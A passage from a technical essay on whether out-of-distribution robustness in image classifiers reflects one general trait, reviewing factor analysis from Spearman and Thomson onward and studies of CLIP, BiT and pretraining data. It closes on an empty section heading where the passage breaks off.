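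### Rotation

Once there are two or more factors, the loadings are no longer unique. Shalizi shows that an analyst can rotate the factors, as one might turn the axes of a map, and get new loadings that fit the data exactly as well. Here are two sets of loadings for four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Solution 1: factor A | Solution 1: factor B | Solution 2: factor C | Solution 2: factor D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
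| Sketches | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Paintings | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Blur | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Noise | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

With several uncorrelated factors, the correlation between two benchmarks is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. Under solution 1, sketches and paintings correlate at 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74, and sketches and blur at 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. Solution 2 is solution 1 rotated by 45 degrees and yields the same correlations, so no amount of data on these four benchmarks could favor one over the other. Solution 1 looks like general robustness plus a contrast between style and corruption, while solution 2 looks like two almost separate abilities. Analysts usually choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret, often one that makes most loadings either large or close to zero, which tends to favor solution 2. Analysts looking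 for a general factor usually prefer something like solution 1.

### Spearman and Thomson

Factor analysis goes back to Charles Spearman, who noticed that schoolchildren's grades in different subjects all correlated. The tetrad equations held fairly well in his data, and Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, took this as evidence of one general factor of intelligence, later known as g. In larger sets of tests, the equations failed by more than chance could explain, and his successors added further factors beside g.

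Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, attacked the inference itself, using dice. Imagine two test scores, each the total of several dice. If the tests share l dice, and have m and k further dice of their own, the scores correlate at

r = l / √((l + m)(l + k)).

Two of Thomson's tests had 20 and 21 dice with five in common, which gives 5/√(20 × 21), or about 0.24.

Thomson designed ten such tests around 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted toward only one test and the other 36 toward two to five, so there was no general factor. He and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's criterion to the scores. The criterion gave a value near 1 when a general factor was present, and the dice scored 1.04. (Spearman's correction for sampling error could push the value above 1.) Thomson also constructed a set of tests that did have a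 general factor and whose theoretical correlations differed from those of his ten tests by only 0.016 on average. He calculated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand subjects even to begin to tell the two sets apart.

Spearman objected that Thomson had chosen the overlaps by hand. Thomson replied that one such arrangement was enough to show that Spearman's tests could not detect the difference, but he wrote that, as far as the mathematics went, the existence of a general ability remained an open question.

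### One hundred invariances and seven benchmarks

In later versions of the theory, Thomson assumed that each test used a random selection of elements. To apply this to robustness, suppose there are 100 invariances that vary independently across classifiers, each with variance 1, so a classifier that is robust to new backgrounds is no more likely than another to be robust to blur. Suppose also that each of seven benchmarks measures the sum of 60 of them, picked at random.

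Any invariance that counts toward one benchmark has a 60% chance of counting toward another, so two benchmarks share 36 invariances on average. Their scores therefore have an average covariance of 36, and each score has a variance of 60, so the average correlation is 36/60 = 0.6. The number of shared invariances has a standard deviation of about 2.4 across pairs, so most correlations fall between 0.52 and 0.68. With 50 classifiers, the sampling error of a correlation of 0.6 is about 0.09, which would hide these differences.

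In the matrix from the earlier example, the first component explains about 66% of the variance, a single factor with loadings of 0.775 fits, and parallel analysis keeps one factor. But the scores come from a hundred independent causes, of which only about three contribute to all seven benchmarks.

Even if two benchmarks draw on different shares of the invariances, p_a and p_b, their expected correlation is √(p_a · p_b), as in a one-factor model with loadings √p_a and √p_b. Shalizi ran 200 simulations in which 50 people took 11 tests that drew on a pool of 500 independent abilities. The standard test of fit rejected the one-factor model about as often as it would have if the model had been true.

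Tredoux (2025) argues in *A Gaggle of g's* that Thomson only cut the general factor into pieces, because an element that can contribute to any test is already a small unit of general ability. The arithmetic of the example gives this some support. If we sum all 100 invariances for each classifier, a benchmark's correlation with that total is 60/√(60 × 100), or 0.775, exactly its loading on the supposed factor. Among classifiers with the same total, the expected correlation between two benchmarks is zero. Statistically, the total is the general factor, and someone could reasonably call it general robustness.

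The two readings of robustness differ, however, in what a developer could do. If robustness is a general trait, a developer might strengthen that one trait, whereas a total of separate invariances rises only when particular invariances do. Two classifiers with the same total may have quite different invariances, so one with a high total could still fail on a new shift that requires invariances it lacks.

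The sampling account predicts that a benchmark's loading should rise with the number of invariances it draws on. Critics of Thomson pointed out that some very narrow mental tests have high loadings on g, that some seemingly unrelated tests correlate more strongly than related ones, and that brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability and leaves the others intact. If a benchmark that changed only the brightness of the pictures had one of the highest loadings, that would similarly count against the sampling account of robustness, unless brightness turned out to involve many invariances.

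The correlations in the example arise because the benchmarks share invariances. If each benchmark summed 14 invariances of its own, all the correlations would be zero. They would become positive again if a common cause in training made the invariances correlate, even weakly. If any two invariances correlated at only 0.1, each sum of 14 would have a variance of 14 + 14 × 13 × 0.1 = 32.2, and two sums would have a covariance of 14 × 14 × 0.1 = 19.6. The benchmarks would then correlate at 19.6 / 32.2 = 0.61, because the independent parts of the invariances largely cancel in the sums while the common part accumulates.

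### Abilities that help one another grow

A third explanation needs neither a general factor nor overlapping tests. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), borrowed a model from ecology in which each species helps the others to grow. In their version, the "species" are mental abilities. Ability x_i grows at the rate

dx_i/dt = a_i · x_i · (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i · Σ_j M_ij · x_j · x_i / K_i,

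where a_i is a growth rate, K_i is the level the ability would reach on its own, and M_ij is the help it gets from ability j. Growth stops when x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij · x_j, so each ability ends up higher than it would have alone, by an amount that depends on all the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities, using independent K values and setting every M_ij to 0.05. The final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well. The eigenvalues looked much like those from another simulation, in which the K values correlated at 0.5 and the abilities did not help one another. The two kinds of model are exactly equivalent in some cases, but if the abilities helped one another only around a circle, for example, no factor model would match the result.

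Something similar could happen when a network trains. A classifier that learns to ignore the pasture behind a cow may rely more on the cow's outline, which would help it recognize sketches of cows. Its invariances to background and to drawing style would be distinct, but they would not have developed independently.

### Which classifiers, benchmarks and images

A factor analysis describes the differences among a particular group of classifiers. Suppose that half of the group was trained on ImageNet and half on a much larger web collection. Within each half, scores on the seven benchmarks are unrelated, but the web-trained half averages two within-half standard deviations higher on every benchmark. In the pooled data, all the correlations are 0.5 and the first component explains 57% of the variance, entirely because of the difference between the two halves. Shalizi notes that, more generally,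 any model with q factors has the same means and covariances as some mixture of q + 1 clusters.

Selection can also weaken the correlations that a real factor produces. Suppose those correlations are 0.6 in a broad group of classifiers. If the analyst keeps only strong classifiers, and this cuts the factor's variance to a quarter of its original value, the correlations drop to about 0.27. Near-copies also make the sampling error hard to estimate, because the formulas assume independent subjects and thirty fine-tuned versions of one network are not independent. Maimon and colleagues' 60 language models, for example, came from 24 families.

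The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. If six versions of blur correlate at 0.8 with one another, and one sketch test and one background test correlate with nothing, the first component explains 62.5% of the variance, although the eight benchmarks measure three unrelated abilities. The variance explained would not show this, but the loadings would, since the sketch and background tests would have loadings of zero on that component. Psychologists call factors that arise only because some tests are near-duplicates "bloated specifics."

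Analysts can also produce a general factor by leaving out the tests that don't fit. In one of Shalizi's random examples, a single factor described 56% of the variance in five scores, and 68% after he dropped the score with the lowest loading. He suspects that intelligence tests have long been selected in this way, since a new test gains acceptance partly by correlating with the old ones. The same could happen to robustness benchmarks if researchers dropped those on which the usual methods showed no gain.

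Finally, corruption benchmarks often apply different changes to the same photographs, which breaks the assumption that the specific parts are uncorrelated. Scores can then correlate even across a group of equally good classifiers, each with a 70% chance of getting any photograph right. If a classifier's answers to the blurred and noisy copies of a photograph are right or wrong together with a correlation of 0.7, its two scores will also correlate at 0.7 across the group. With large test sets, this chance variation is small compared with real differences in skill, but it may account for most of the variation in scores among classifiers of nearly equal accuracy. Using different photographs for each benchmark avoids this problem.

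### Changing one element

A general factor, overlapping benchmarks, a common cause and invariances that strengthen one another can all produce the same correlations, so more data of the same sort won't distinguish them. An experimenter has to change one element and see which scores change. For example, a team could retrain the animal classifier with the pasture cut out of half the cow pictures, then compare its scores on all seven benchmarks with the original's.

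If the change works through a general factor, all seven scores should move in proportion to their loadings. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations on a benchmark with a loading of 0.9 would come with a gain of 0.2 on one with a loading of 0.6. If the benchmarks sample independent invariances, as in the worked example, changing one invariance should move only about four of the seven scores. If the benchmarks share no invariances and only a common cause links them, changing one invariance should move one score, while changing the cause would move them all. If the invariances help each other develop, a change to one early in training would spread to the others, but disabling one in the finished network would affect only the benchmarks that use it.

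A single experiment could mislead, because the team may have picked one of the few invariances that count toward every benchmark, or may have changed only the specific part of one score and missed the general factor. Making several different changes and comparing the patterns of gains is more informative. In the discussion under dynomight's *Factors of mental and physical abilities* (2021), a commenter compares g to temperature. Light, friction and chemical reactions can all heat an object, but once it is hot, its behavior doesn't depend on which of them heated it. If robustness is like that, removing pasture, adding drawings and adding blurred pictures should all raise the seven scores in the same proportions. If each change produces its own pattern, the changes are not acting through one trait.

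Psychologists can rarely run such experiments on people, but a machine-learning team can train the same network twice, changing one thing. The team still needs several copies for each condition, because scores also vary with the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues' pixelation scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With that much variation and five copies per condition, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the team could not reliably detect a gain of less than about 3 points.

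## Factor analyses of robustness scores

Two research teams have applied these methods to the robustness of image classifiers. Djolonga and colleagues removed the effect of ordinary accuracy from their scores and found one remaining dimension of variation. Wenzel and colleagues analyzed far more networks and found four factors, one of which appeared only in OOD scores. Either result could look like evidence of general robustness, so it matters how each team built its table of scores.

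### One dimension beyond ImageNet accuracy

For each of 23 robustness measures, Djolonga and colleagues fitted a line that predicts a model's score from its ImageNet accuracy, and kept the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted scores. They ran a principal component analysis on the table of residuals (39 models by 23 measures) and calculated the share of variance that each of the first four components explained. To test for significance, they repeated the calculation on 1,000 shuffled versions of the table. Only the first component explained significantly more variance in the real residuals than in the shuffled ones.

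Some factor other than a linear effect of ImageNet accuracy therefore raised or lowered several of the scores together. On the general-trait view, that factor is robustness.

If so, the trait was only weakly related to how well the models learned new tasks. Djolonga and colleagues also measured how well each model adapted to 19 new tasks after training on 1,000 examples of each. Average robustness correlated with this transfer score at 0.73, but subtracting ImageNet accuracy from average robustness reduced the correlation to 0.12. With 39 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.12 runs from about −0.20 to 0.42, which rules out a strong link. A trait that came from generally better visual features would probably also help a model learn new tasks.

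The team also tested how much each robustness measure helps to tell their 12 model families apart. They trained a simple classifier to predict a model's family from its ImageNet accuracy, then added one or two robustness scores as inputs. Most measures improved its predictions only slightly. The most useful ones came from photographs and videos outside ImageNet, such as ObjectNet, while altered copies of ImageNet pictures added very little.

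### Other ways to get one component

The 23 measures overlap a good deal. They appear to consist of eight scores on whole datasets and one score for each of 15 artificial corruptions, such as blur and noise. One of the eight is an overall corruption score, a weighted combination of the 15 individual ones. All 16 come from the same photographs, the ImageNet validation set. Two video collections supply two scores each, one for a single frame and a stricter one that counts a frame as correct only if the classifier also gets the neighboring frames right.

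Overlap on this scale could produce the result without any general trait. Suppose the 16 corruption residuals correlate at 0.6 with one another, and no other residuals correlate at all. The first eigenvalue is then 1 + 15 × 0.6 = 10, or 43% of the total variance of 23. For unrelated scores in a table of this size, Braeken and van Assen's formula gives a largest eigenvalue of about 3.1. The first component would therefore pass the test easily, although it would measure only resistance to corruption. The test would also miss abilities that only a few measures share. If two of the remaining measures shared a second ability and correlated at 0.6, their eigenvalue would be 1.6, below the roughly 2.4 that the second component of shuffled data reaches.

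Djolonga and colleagues published the variance explained but not the loadings, which would show whether the real component covers new photographs and videos as well as corruptions. Taori and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.24) between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness to the new photographs in ImageNetV2, which suggests that the component does not cover both equally.

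Curvature is another possible source of a shared dimension. Djolonga and colleagues describe a plain linear regression on accuracy, without the logit transformation that straightens the relationship. Suppose the models differ only in general accuracy, with logit(acc_OOD) = logit(acc_ID) − 1.5 on every measure. Models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% would then score 25.1%, 34.2%, 47.2% and 55.8%. A straight line through the weakest and strongest models predicts 37.4% and 49.7% for the two in between, so their actual scores are 3.2 and 2.5 points below the line. The same dip would appear on every measure, and a principal component analysis would extract it as a shared dimension. The sample was wide enough for this to matter, ranging from networks trained on a tenth of ImageNet to some of the largest classifiers of the time.

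The choice of models matters too. All 39 were convolutional networks. About a third belonged to the BiT family and differed only in size and pretraining data, which was ImageNet, a set ten times larger, or JFT, a collection of about 300 million images. Djolonga and colleagues found that more data and larger networks raised OOD accuracy much more than ImageNet accuracy, so a single component could simply separate the large models trained on more data from the rest. The other families used different training methods, including self-supervised learning, adversarial examples and unlabeled video, but most of these methods had only two or three models, too few for a method with its own pattern of strengths to produce a second component above chance.

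Some models that Djolonga and colleagues left out are much more robust to one kind of shift than to another. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) compared how much of their ImageNet accuracy classifiers kept under natural shifts, such as sketches and unusual poses, and under artificial ones, such as blur, noise and compression. The largest CLIP model tested kept 94% of its accuracy under natural shifts but only 68% under artificial ones. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 39% under natural shifts and 65% under artificial ones. A very large EfficientNet, trained partly on unlabeled images, kept about 81% under both.

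The two kinds of robustness correlate at 0.52 across the 16 models for which Feuer and colleagues report both. Controlling for ImageNet accuracy lowers the correlation to about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.69, which is too wide to show whether the two are related. Still, a component analysis that included many CLIP models and many adversarially trained models might well find two dimensions beyond accuracy, whereas Djolonga and colleagues found one.

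### Four factors from thousands of networks

Wenzel and colleagues took nine network designs already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned each one separately on 36 datasets, with many settings. Fine-tuning means continuing a network's training on a smaller dataset. The datasets belong to ten tasks. Those in the same task have the same categories but different pictures, such as photographs of household objects in one and clip art of them in another. A network's OOD datasets are the others in the same task as the dataset it was fine-tuned on.

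The whole study covers more than 31,000 networks, but the factor analysis covers only those that trained on a full dataset, at most 7,776 by Wenzel and colleagues' count. They scored each network on six metrics:

- classification error
- negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily
- calibration error, the gap between the probabilities a network assigns to its answers and how often those answers are right
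- error under adversarial attacks of two sizes (two metrics)
- demographic disparity, which here estimates how unevenly a network treats groups of images that an algorithm has picked out

They computed all six measures on both ID and OOD data, and all but the adversarial errors on corrupted copies of the ID data, which gave 16 columns.

Wenzel and colleagues kept four factors, following the Kaiser rule of keeping those with eigenvalues of at least 1. The rule is less of a worry here than it was for Maimon and colleagues' 60 language models, because with 7,776 independent rows, unrelated scores would produce a largest eigenvalue of only about 1.09. But the networks are not independent, since they come from just nine pretrained starting points. Wenzel and colleagues used a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated, and other standard rotations gave much the same loadings.

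| Factor | Scores with high loadings |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Classification error and log-likelihood on ID, corrupted and OOD data; adversarial error |
| OOD | Almost all OOD scores, and no others |
| Calibration | Calibration error |
| Disparity | Demographic disparity |

Errors on corrupted and adversarially attacked images varied with ordinary error and had almost no OOD component. Wenzel and colleagues conclude that artificial changes to images do not fully mimic real distribution shifts. Hesse and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant correlation between adversarial and corruption robustness. But they measured robustness relative to a model's accuracy, whereas Wenzel and colleagues analyzed raw errors, which depend strongly on general accuracy.

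Two of the four factors describe kinds of metric and have little to do with kinds of shift. The accuracy and OOD factors are more relevant to the dispute. The OOD scores have their own factor, which is evidence against explaining robustness by general accuracy alone, but that factor could still represent one ability or many.

The factor analysis cannot show whether robustness is one general trait or a set of separate invariances, because Wenzel and colleagues averaged each metric over all of a network's OOD datasets before they ran it. Suppose one network gets 80% of sketches and 40% of photographs right, and another gets 40% of sketches and 80% of photographs right. Both average 60%, so they have the same OOD accuracy in the table. The average would combine skill with sketches and skill with photographs into one number even if the two were completely independent. The six OOD columns would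 then share a factor simply because all six are computed from the same pictures.

Putting networks for all 36 datasets into one table creates a further problem, because some datasets are far harder than others and some are much further from their OOD counterparts. For example, DeiT, a vision transformer and one of the nine designs, had an average OOD error of 16% on the tumor images of Camelyon17, 66% on Terra Incognita's wildlife photographs from cameras in different places, and 94% on the cell images of RXRX1. The gap between its OOD and ID error was about 1 point on RXRX1 and 53 points on Terra Incognita. Averaged across all tasks, the nine designs differed much less, with OOD errors from 36% to 44% and gaps from 26 to 30 points.

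Most of the variation in the OOD columns therefore probably comes from the datasets, not the networks. A network trained on a Terra Incognita dataset would have poor OOD scores however robust it was, so the OOD factor may largely reflect how severe each dataset's shift is. Wenzel and colleagues warn of this problem in their correlation analysis, noting that pooling dataset pairs can suggest a trend that no single pair has. There they compute correlations for each pair and then average them. For the factor analysis, they report standardizing the columns but don't report removing differences between datasets.

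### The order of the networks

The rest of the study looks at individual pairs of datasets, one for training and one for OOD testing. There are 172 such pairs, and Wenzel and colleagues plotted ID accuracy against OOD accuracy for each. They describe four patterns:

- The accuracies rise together, as they do for networks that trained on clip art and faced sketches.
- The points form a nearly vertical band, as they do for networks that went from sketches to photographs in a dataset called PACS.
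- The points lie flat near zero, because nothing the networks learned carried over. Networks that trained on infographics all failed on quick doodles.
- The points form a cloud with no clear trend, as they did for some pairs of camera locations in Terra Incognita.

The pattern depends mostly on the task. In nearly all the pairs from DomainNet and OfficeHome, which mix photographs with drawings and other styles, the accuracies rise together. Pairs from SVIRO, a set of simulated pictures of car back seats, almost always show a vertical band. SVIRO covers ten car models and supplies 90 of the 172 pairs, so a simple count of pairs would overstate how common vertical bands are.

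General accuracy cannot explain a vertical band, since networks with the same ID accuracy get very different results on the new data. Wenzel and colleagues rejected one possible explanation, that the ID test has become so easy that it no longer separates good networks from bad ones. If that were right, they argue, the same models should do best on every dataset, but the order of the models seemed to be "largely random" from one dataset pair to another.

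The separate-invariances view predicts this kind of reordering. If robustness were a general trait of a network's design or pretraining, the order should have stayed roughly stable. But the evidence is thin. The remark appears in a footnote without a statistic, and Wenzel and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so some of the reordering may come from the random seed. The networks also differ between training datasets, because each was fine-tuned separately, so a design could be robust after fine-tuning on one dataset but not on another.

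### Accuracy on other shifted data

Another result from the same study suggests that robustness is partly general. Even at fixed ID accuracy, a network's accuracy on other OOD datasets in its task helped to predict its accuracy on a given one. Accuracy on corrupted images was much less informative. Wenzel and colleagues averaged rank correlations with equal weight for each task and found that error on corrupted images correlated with OOD error at 0.44, nearly as high as ID error did (0.49). After they adjusted for ID error, the correlation fell to 0.01.

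The help from other OOD datasets means that networks that did unexpectedly well on some unfamiliar datasets also tended to do so on others. Unrelated invariances would not produce this pattern.

Accuracy on one unfamiliar dataset can predict a finished network's accuracy on another even if the designs rank differently from one training dataset to the next. Suppose a design fine-tuned on paintings keeps most of what it learned in pretraining and copes well with photographs, clip art and sketches. Fine-tuned on photographs, it may lose more of what it learned and cope badly with everything else. Each finished network would then perform consistently across unfamiliar datasets, but the design's rank would depend on the training dataset. If this is what happened, whatever the scores share belongs to the finished network and the task, and can't be inferred from the design.

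It may also be narrower than a general trait, because the OOD datasets within a task often differ from the training data in the same way. In SVIRO, every unfamiliar dataset is another car interior, and in Terra Incognita it is another camera location. A network that is accurate on one new car may be accurate on a second without being any better at classifying sketches. Four of the ten tasks, including Camelyon17, have only one OOD dataset, so they contributed nothing to this finding. Accuracy over several datasets is also a better predictor partly because it is less noisy than accuracy on one.

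Scores on corrupted images also predicted OOD accuracy better for networks trained on artificial pictures, such as clip art, and tested on real ones than for networks trained and tested the other way around. If corruption scores measured one general trait, how well they predict OOD accuracy should not depend so much on the direction of the shift.

Wenzel and colleagues' networks would allow a sharper test than their factor analysis. Up to 216 networks trained on each full DomainNet dataset, and each network has scores on five OOD datasets. An analyst could keep those five scores in separate columns, remove the effect of ID accuracy on the logit scale, and compare the eigenvalues of the residuals with those of shuffled residuals. A general trait should produce one large eigenvalue with sizeable loadings on all five columns, whereas separate invariances should produce several smaller eigenvalues,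 or one factor for drawings and another for photographs. Repeating the analysis for each training dataset would show whether the factors stay the same. Because the 216 networks share only nine designs, even this test would reflect the effects of fine-tuning more than differences between models.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A common component across varied models may not appear among copies of one model. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between scores on different corruptions among their 50 copies of ResNet-50 and their 30 copies of BiT. They found a similar pattern in language with BERT, a model that developers often adapt to new tasks. They trained BERT five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

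The 100 resulting models had nearly the same accuracy on the standard test, between 83.4% and 84.4%. Their scores varied much more on stress tests with spelling errors, antonyms, added negations or arithmetic. Correlations between different stress tests were mostly between −0.3 and 0.3. The antonym and spelling tests each had two versions, one with text from familiar genres and one with text from unfamiliar genres. Scores on the two versions correlated at about 0.8, so the low correlations between different tests are not just measurement noise. The negation and word overlap tests correlated at 0.4 to 0.5, which suggests they share something. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that such models can differ along many dimensions.

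Their image results show how two scores can be uncorrelated among copies of one model but almost perfectly correlated across models. On pictures with strongly reduced contrast, the ResNet-50 copies averaged 9.1% and the BiT copies 46.2%. On pictures with motion blur, the averages were 10.0% and 51.5%. Within each group, the standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.9 points. Even if the two scores were uncorrelated within each group, pooling the 80 networks would give a correlation above 0.99, because the groups differ by about 40 points on both scores.

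Djolonga and colleagues' sample resembles the pooled group because it mixes models with very different data and sizes. The single component they found is therefore compatible with the seed results, whether it reflects a general trait or separate skills that larger models acquire together from richer data. Distinguishing these two explanations requires an experiment that varies the training data.

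### Language models: skills and dispositions

Wenzel and colleagues' study appears to be the most recent factor analysis of robustness to distribution shift. Recent work on language models applies the same statistical methods to skills and dispositions, not to robustness to shift.

Maimon and colleagues interpreted the eight factors behind their 44 benchmarks as skills, such as general language understanding, work with long documents, specialist knowledge, and graduate-level reasoning. Benchmarks that look alike did not always share a factor. Two tests of whether one text follows from another had their highest loadings on different factors, while a test on news sentences and a test on legal contracts shared one. The name of a robustness test may be an equally poor guide to the abilities it measures.

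None of the eight factors concerns robustness, and the study's design would have hidden differences in robustness to prompt wording. Maimon and colleagues wrote three prompts for each benchmark and averaged the scores, so a model that did well with one wording and badly with another could have the same score as a model that did moderately well with all three. To study this kind of robustness, they would have had to keep the three scores separate and analyze the differences.

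*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) studies how training a model on one trait changes its other traits. The "distribution" in its title is the training on that one trait, so the paper is less close to the question than the title suggests. The researchers pushed two versions of Qwen3.5-9B and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B toward one trait at a time, such as narcissism, cooperation or the reverse of caution about risk. They used instructions, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 sample answers, or reinforcement learning. Another language model then scored the results on all 24 traits.

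They ran the factor analysis on 19 of the traits, treating the 73 to 89 altered versions of each model as a population. Three factors explained about half of the variance. Narcissism, claims of superintelligence and a taste for risk loaded most heavily on one. Another contrasted agreeableness and care for the user with punitiveness, and the third combined honesty and humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics. The factors matched closely across the three models. The number of factors depended heavily on how many altered versions they included. Parallel analysis supported three factors for both Qwen models and four for Nemotron, but only one or two when they used just the 14 to 18 versions that fine-tuning had pushed toward a trait.

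Three factors among 19 traits would suggest that language models' dispositions are far from independent, but some of the variation may come from fine-tuning itself. Hunter and colleagues found that the average side effect of training on other traits predicted the side effects of training on a new one, with a rank correlation of 0.58. Even fine-tuning on data that targeted no particular trait moved the models somewhat in the same direction. These shared side effects could make traits correlate even if the traits themselves are unrelated, just as richer pretraining data could make separate invariances correlate.

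Unlike the analyses of image classifiers, this study changed one trait at a time, so it can test whether changing either of two traits also changes the other. Fine-tuning for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 on the researchers' standardized scale, but fine-tuning for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged (−0.08). If a shared factor had caused the first effect, fine-tuning for narcissism should have lowered honesty and humility too. Across all pairs of traits, the rank correlation between the effect of one trait on another and the reverse effect was 0.18 for fine-tuning and 0.56 for reinforcement learning. How traits move together therefore depends partly on the training method, which a factor analysis of finished models would not reveal.

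## Experiments that change the pretraining data

Varied pretraining data are a likely shared cause of the correlations between robustness scores. Researchers can test this by changing only the pretraining data and keeping the rest of training the same.

### More images

Djolonga and colleagues pretrained copies of ResNet-101x3, a network deeper than ResNet-50 and three times as wide, on subsets of ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset related to ImageNet. The subsets contained 1.28 million images (the size of ImageNet), 2.6 million, 5.2 million, 9 million and 13 million. They trained on each subset for five different lengths, from about 113,000 steps to 1.1 million, where one step updates the network on 1,024 images. They then trained every copy in the same way on ImageNet to classify images into its 1,000 categories.

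The model from the largest, longest run made 20% to 30% fewer errors than the model from the smallest, shortest run on most of the shifted test sets. For example, an error rate of 60% would fall to between 42% and 48%. The gains were smallest on YouTube-BB, one of the two video collections.

Some of this comes from longer training, because the two runs differ about tenfold in steps as well as in images. But with fewer than all 13 million images, the network did worse after 1.12 million steps than after 457,000. Djolonga and colleagues also report that more data always helped at a fixed training length. The larger ResNet-101x3 had errors 5% to 20% lower than ResNet-50.

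To see which invariances had grown, the team built a synthetic test set called SI-Score. They pasted 614 objects from 62 categories onto 867 nature photographs and varied the objects' size, position and rotation, which gave about 612,000 images. To measure how evenly a network performs across positions, they recorded its accuracy at 441 points on a grid and divided each figure by the 95th percentile. With more pretraining data, performance became more even across positions, sizes and rotations, and the effect was stronger in the larger network. Small objects, covering 10% to 20% of the picture, gained the most.

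As with Hesse and colleagues' scores, dividing by accuracy does not fully remove the effect of general accuracy, so the results may be more even partly because the networks were better overall.

### What makes CLIP robust

CLIP trains one network to encode pictures and another to encode captions, each as a list of numbers, using a contrastive loss that pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. To classify a photograph, the user encodes phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and picks the one whose encoding is closest to the photograph's. OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12.

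Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of language in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss. They ruled out size because Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves a model on the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift.

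"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested whether training on language makes CLIP more robust. The study recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images, then trained a CLIP model on the images with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same images with category labels. The two models followed roughly the same trend lines of accuracy under distribution shift against ImageNet accuracy, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised the CLIP model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

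They then ran the reverse test on YFCC, a set of 14.8 million captioned photographs. They started with a network trained on the images alone, by matching altered versions of the same picture, and searched the captions for ImageNet category names to label 1.7 million images. After fine-tuning on those labels, the network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

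The other two explanations, prompts and contrastive training, also failed. Over a hundred variations in the prompts produced no more effective robustness than mixing a model's answers with random guesses would, and models trained on ImageNet images with contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness. The training distribution was the only explanation left, and Fang and colleagues conclude that its greater diversity makes CLIP robust.

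The experiments support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. ImageNet and YFCC differ in many ways besides diversity, and the researchers did not vary diversity alone. Shi and colleagues' correction, which holds accuracy on both datasets fixed, also removes most of the YFCC models' advantage. If diversity itself mattered, combining several web collections should help.

### No source is best on every shift

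In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six collections of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs each: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions, Shutterstock, RedCaps (from Reddit) and WIT (from Wikipedia). They used the same network design throughout and tested on four shifted versions of ImageNet.

The best pretraining source depended on the shift. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, while those trained on RedCaps had the most effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the others on ImageNet-R's paintings and sculptures. On ImageNetV2, all six sources gave the same effective robustness. If the sources differed only in how much of one general trait they gave models, they should have ranked in roughly the same order on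 every shift where they differed.

Mixing YFCC and LAION gave models a trend line between those of the two sources, rather than combining the sources' strengths. This was true with 7.5 million pairs from each source and with all 30 million pairs. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, gave the same line as training one model on the mixture.

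Nguyen and colleagues explain this by extending Miller and colleagues' linear model. Each dataset now has its own signal direction: θ for the training data, θ₁ for the ID test set and θ₂ for the shifted one. On the probit scale, the line relating shifted to ID accuracy has the slope

cos(θ₂, θ) · ρ₂ / (cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how strong the signal is relative to the noise in each test set. The size of the training set and the training algorithm cancel out. A slope closer to 1 means more robustness, and a mixture of two sources has a signal that is the weighted average of theirs.

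Suppose all the directions lie in one plane, with equal signal strength and equal noise. The ID test set's direction is at 0°, and the directions of two shifted sets are at 60° and −30°. Source A's direction is at 10° and source B's is at 30°, so an equal mixture's direction is at 20°.

| Training data | Slope, shifted set at 60° | Slope, shifted set at −30° |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.65 | 0.78 |
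| Source B | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Equal mixture | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Source B is better for one shift and source A for the other, and the mixture falls in between on both. Robustness here depends on both the training data and the test set, so no single number describes how robust a source makes a model.

A real network can learn many features side by side, so mixing data sources need not dilute robustness. The experiments were also small compared with web-scale training, although Nguyen and colleagues argue that CLIP models of very different sizes share the same trend lines. A mixture may still be a sensible choice for a team that does not know which shift it will face, since it beats the worse source on each shift.

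### Pretraining for a later task

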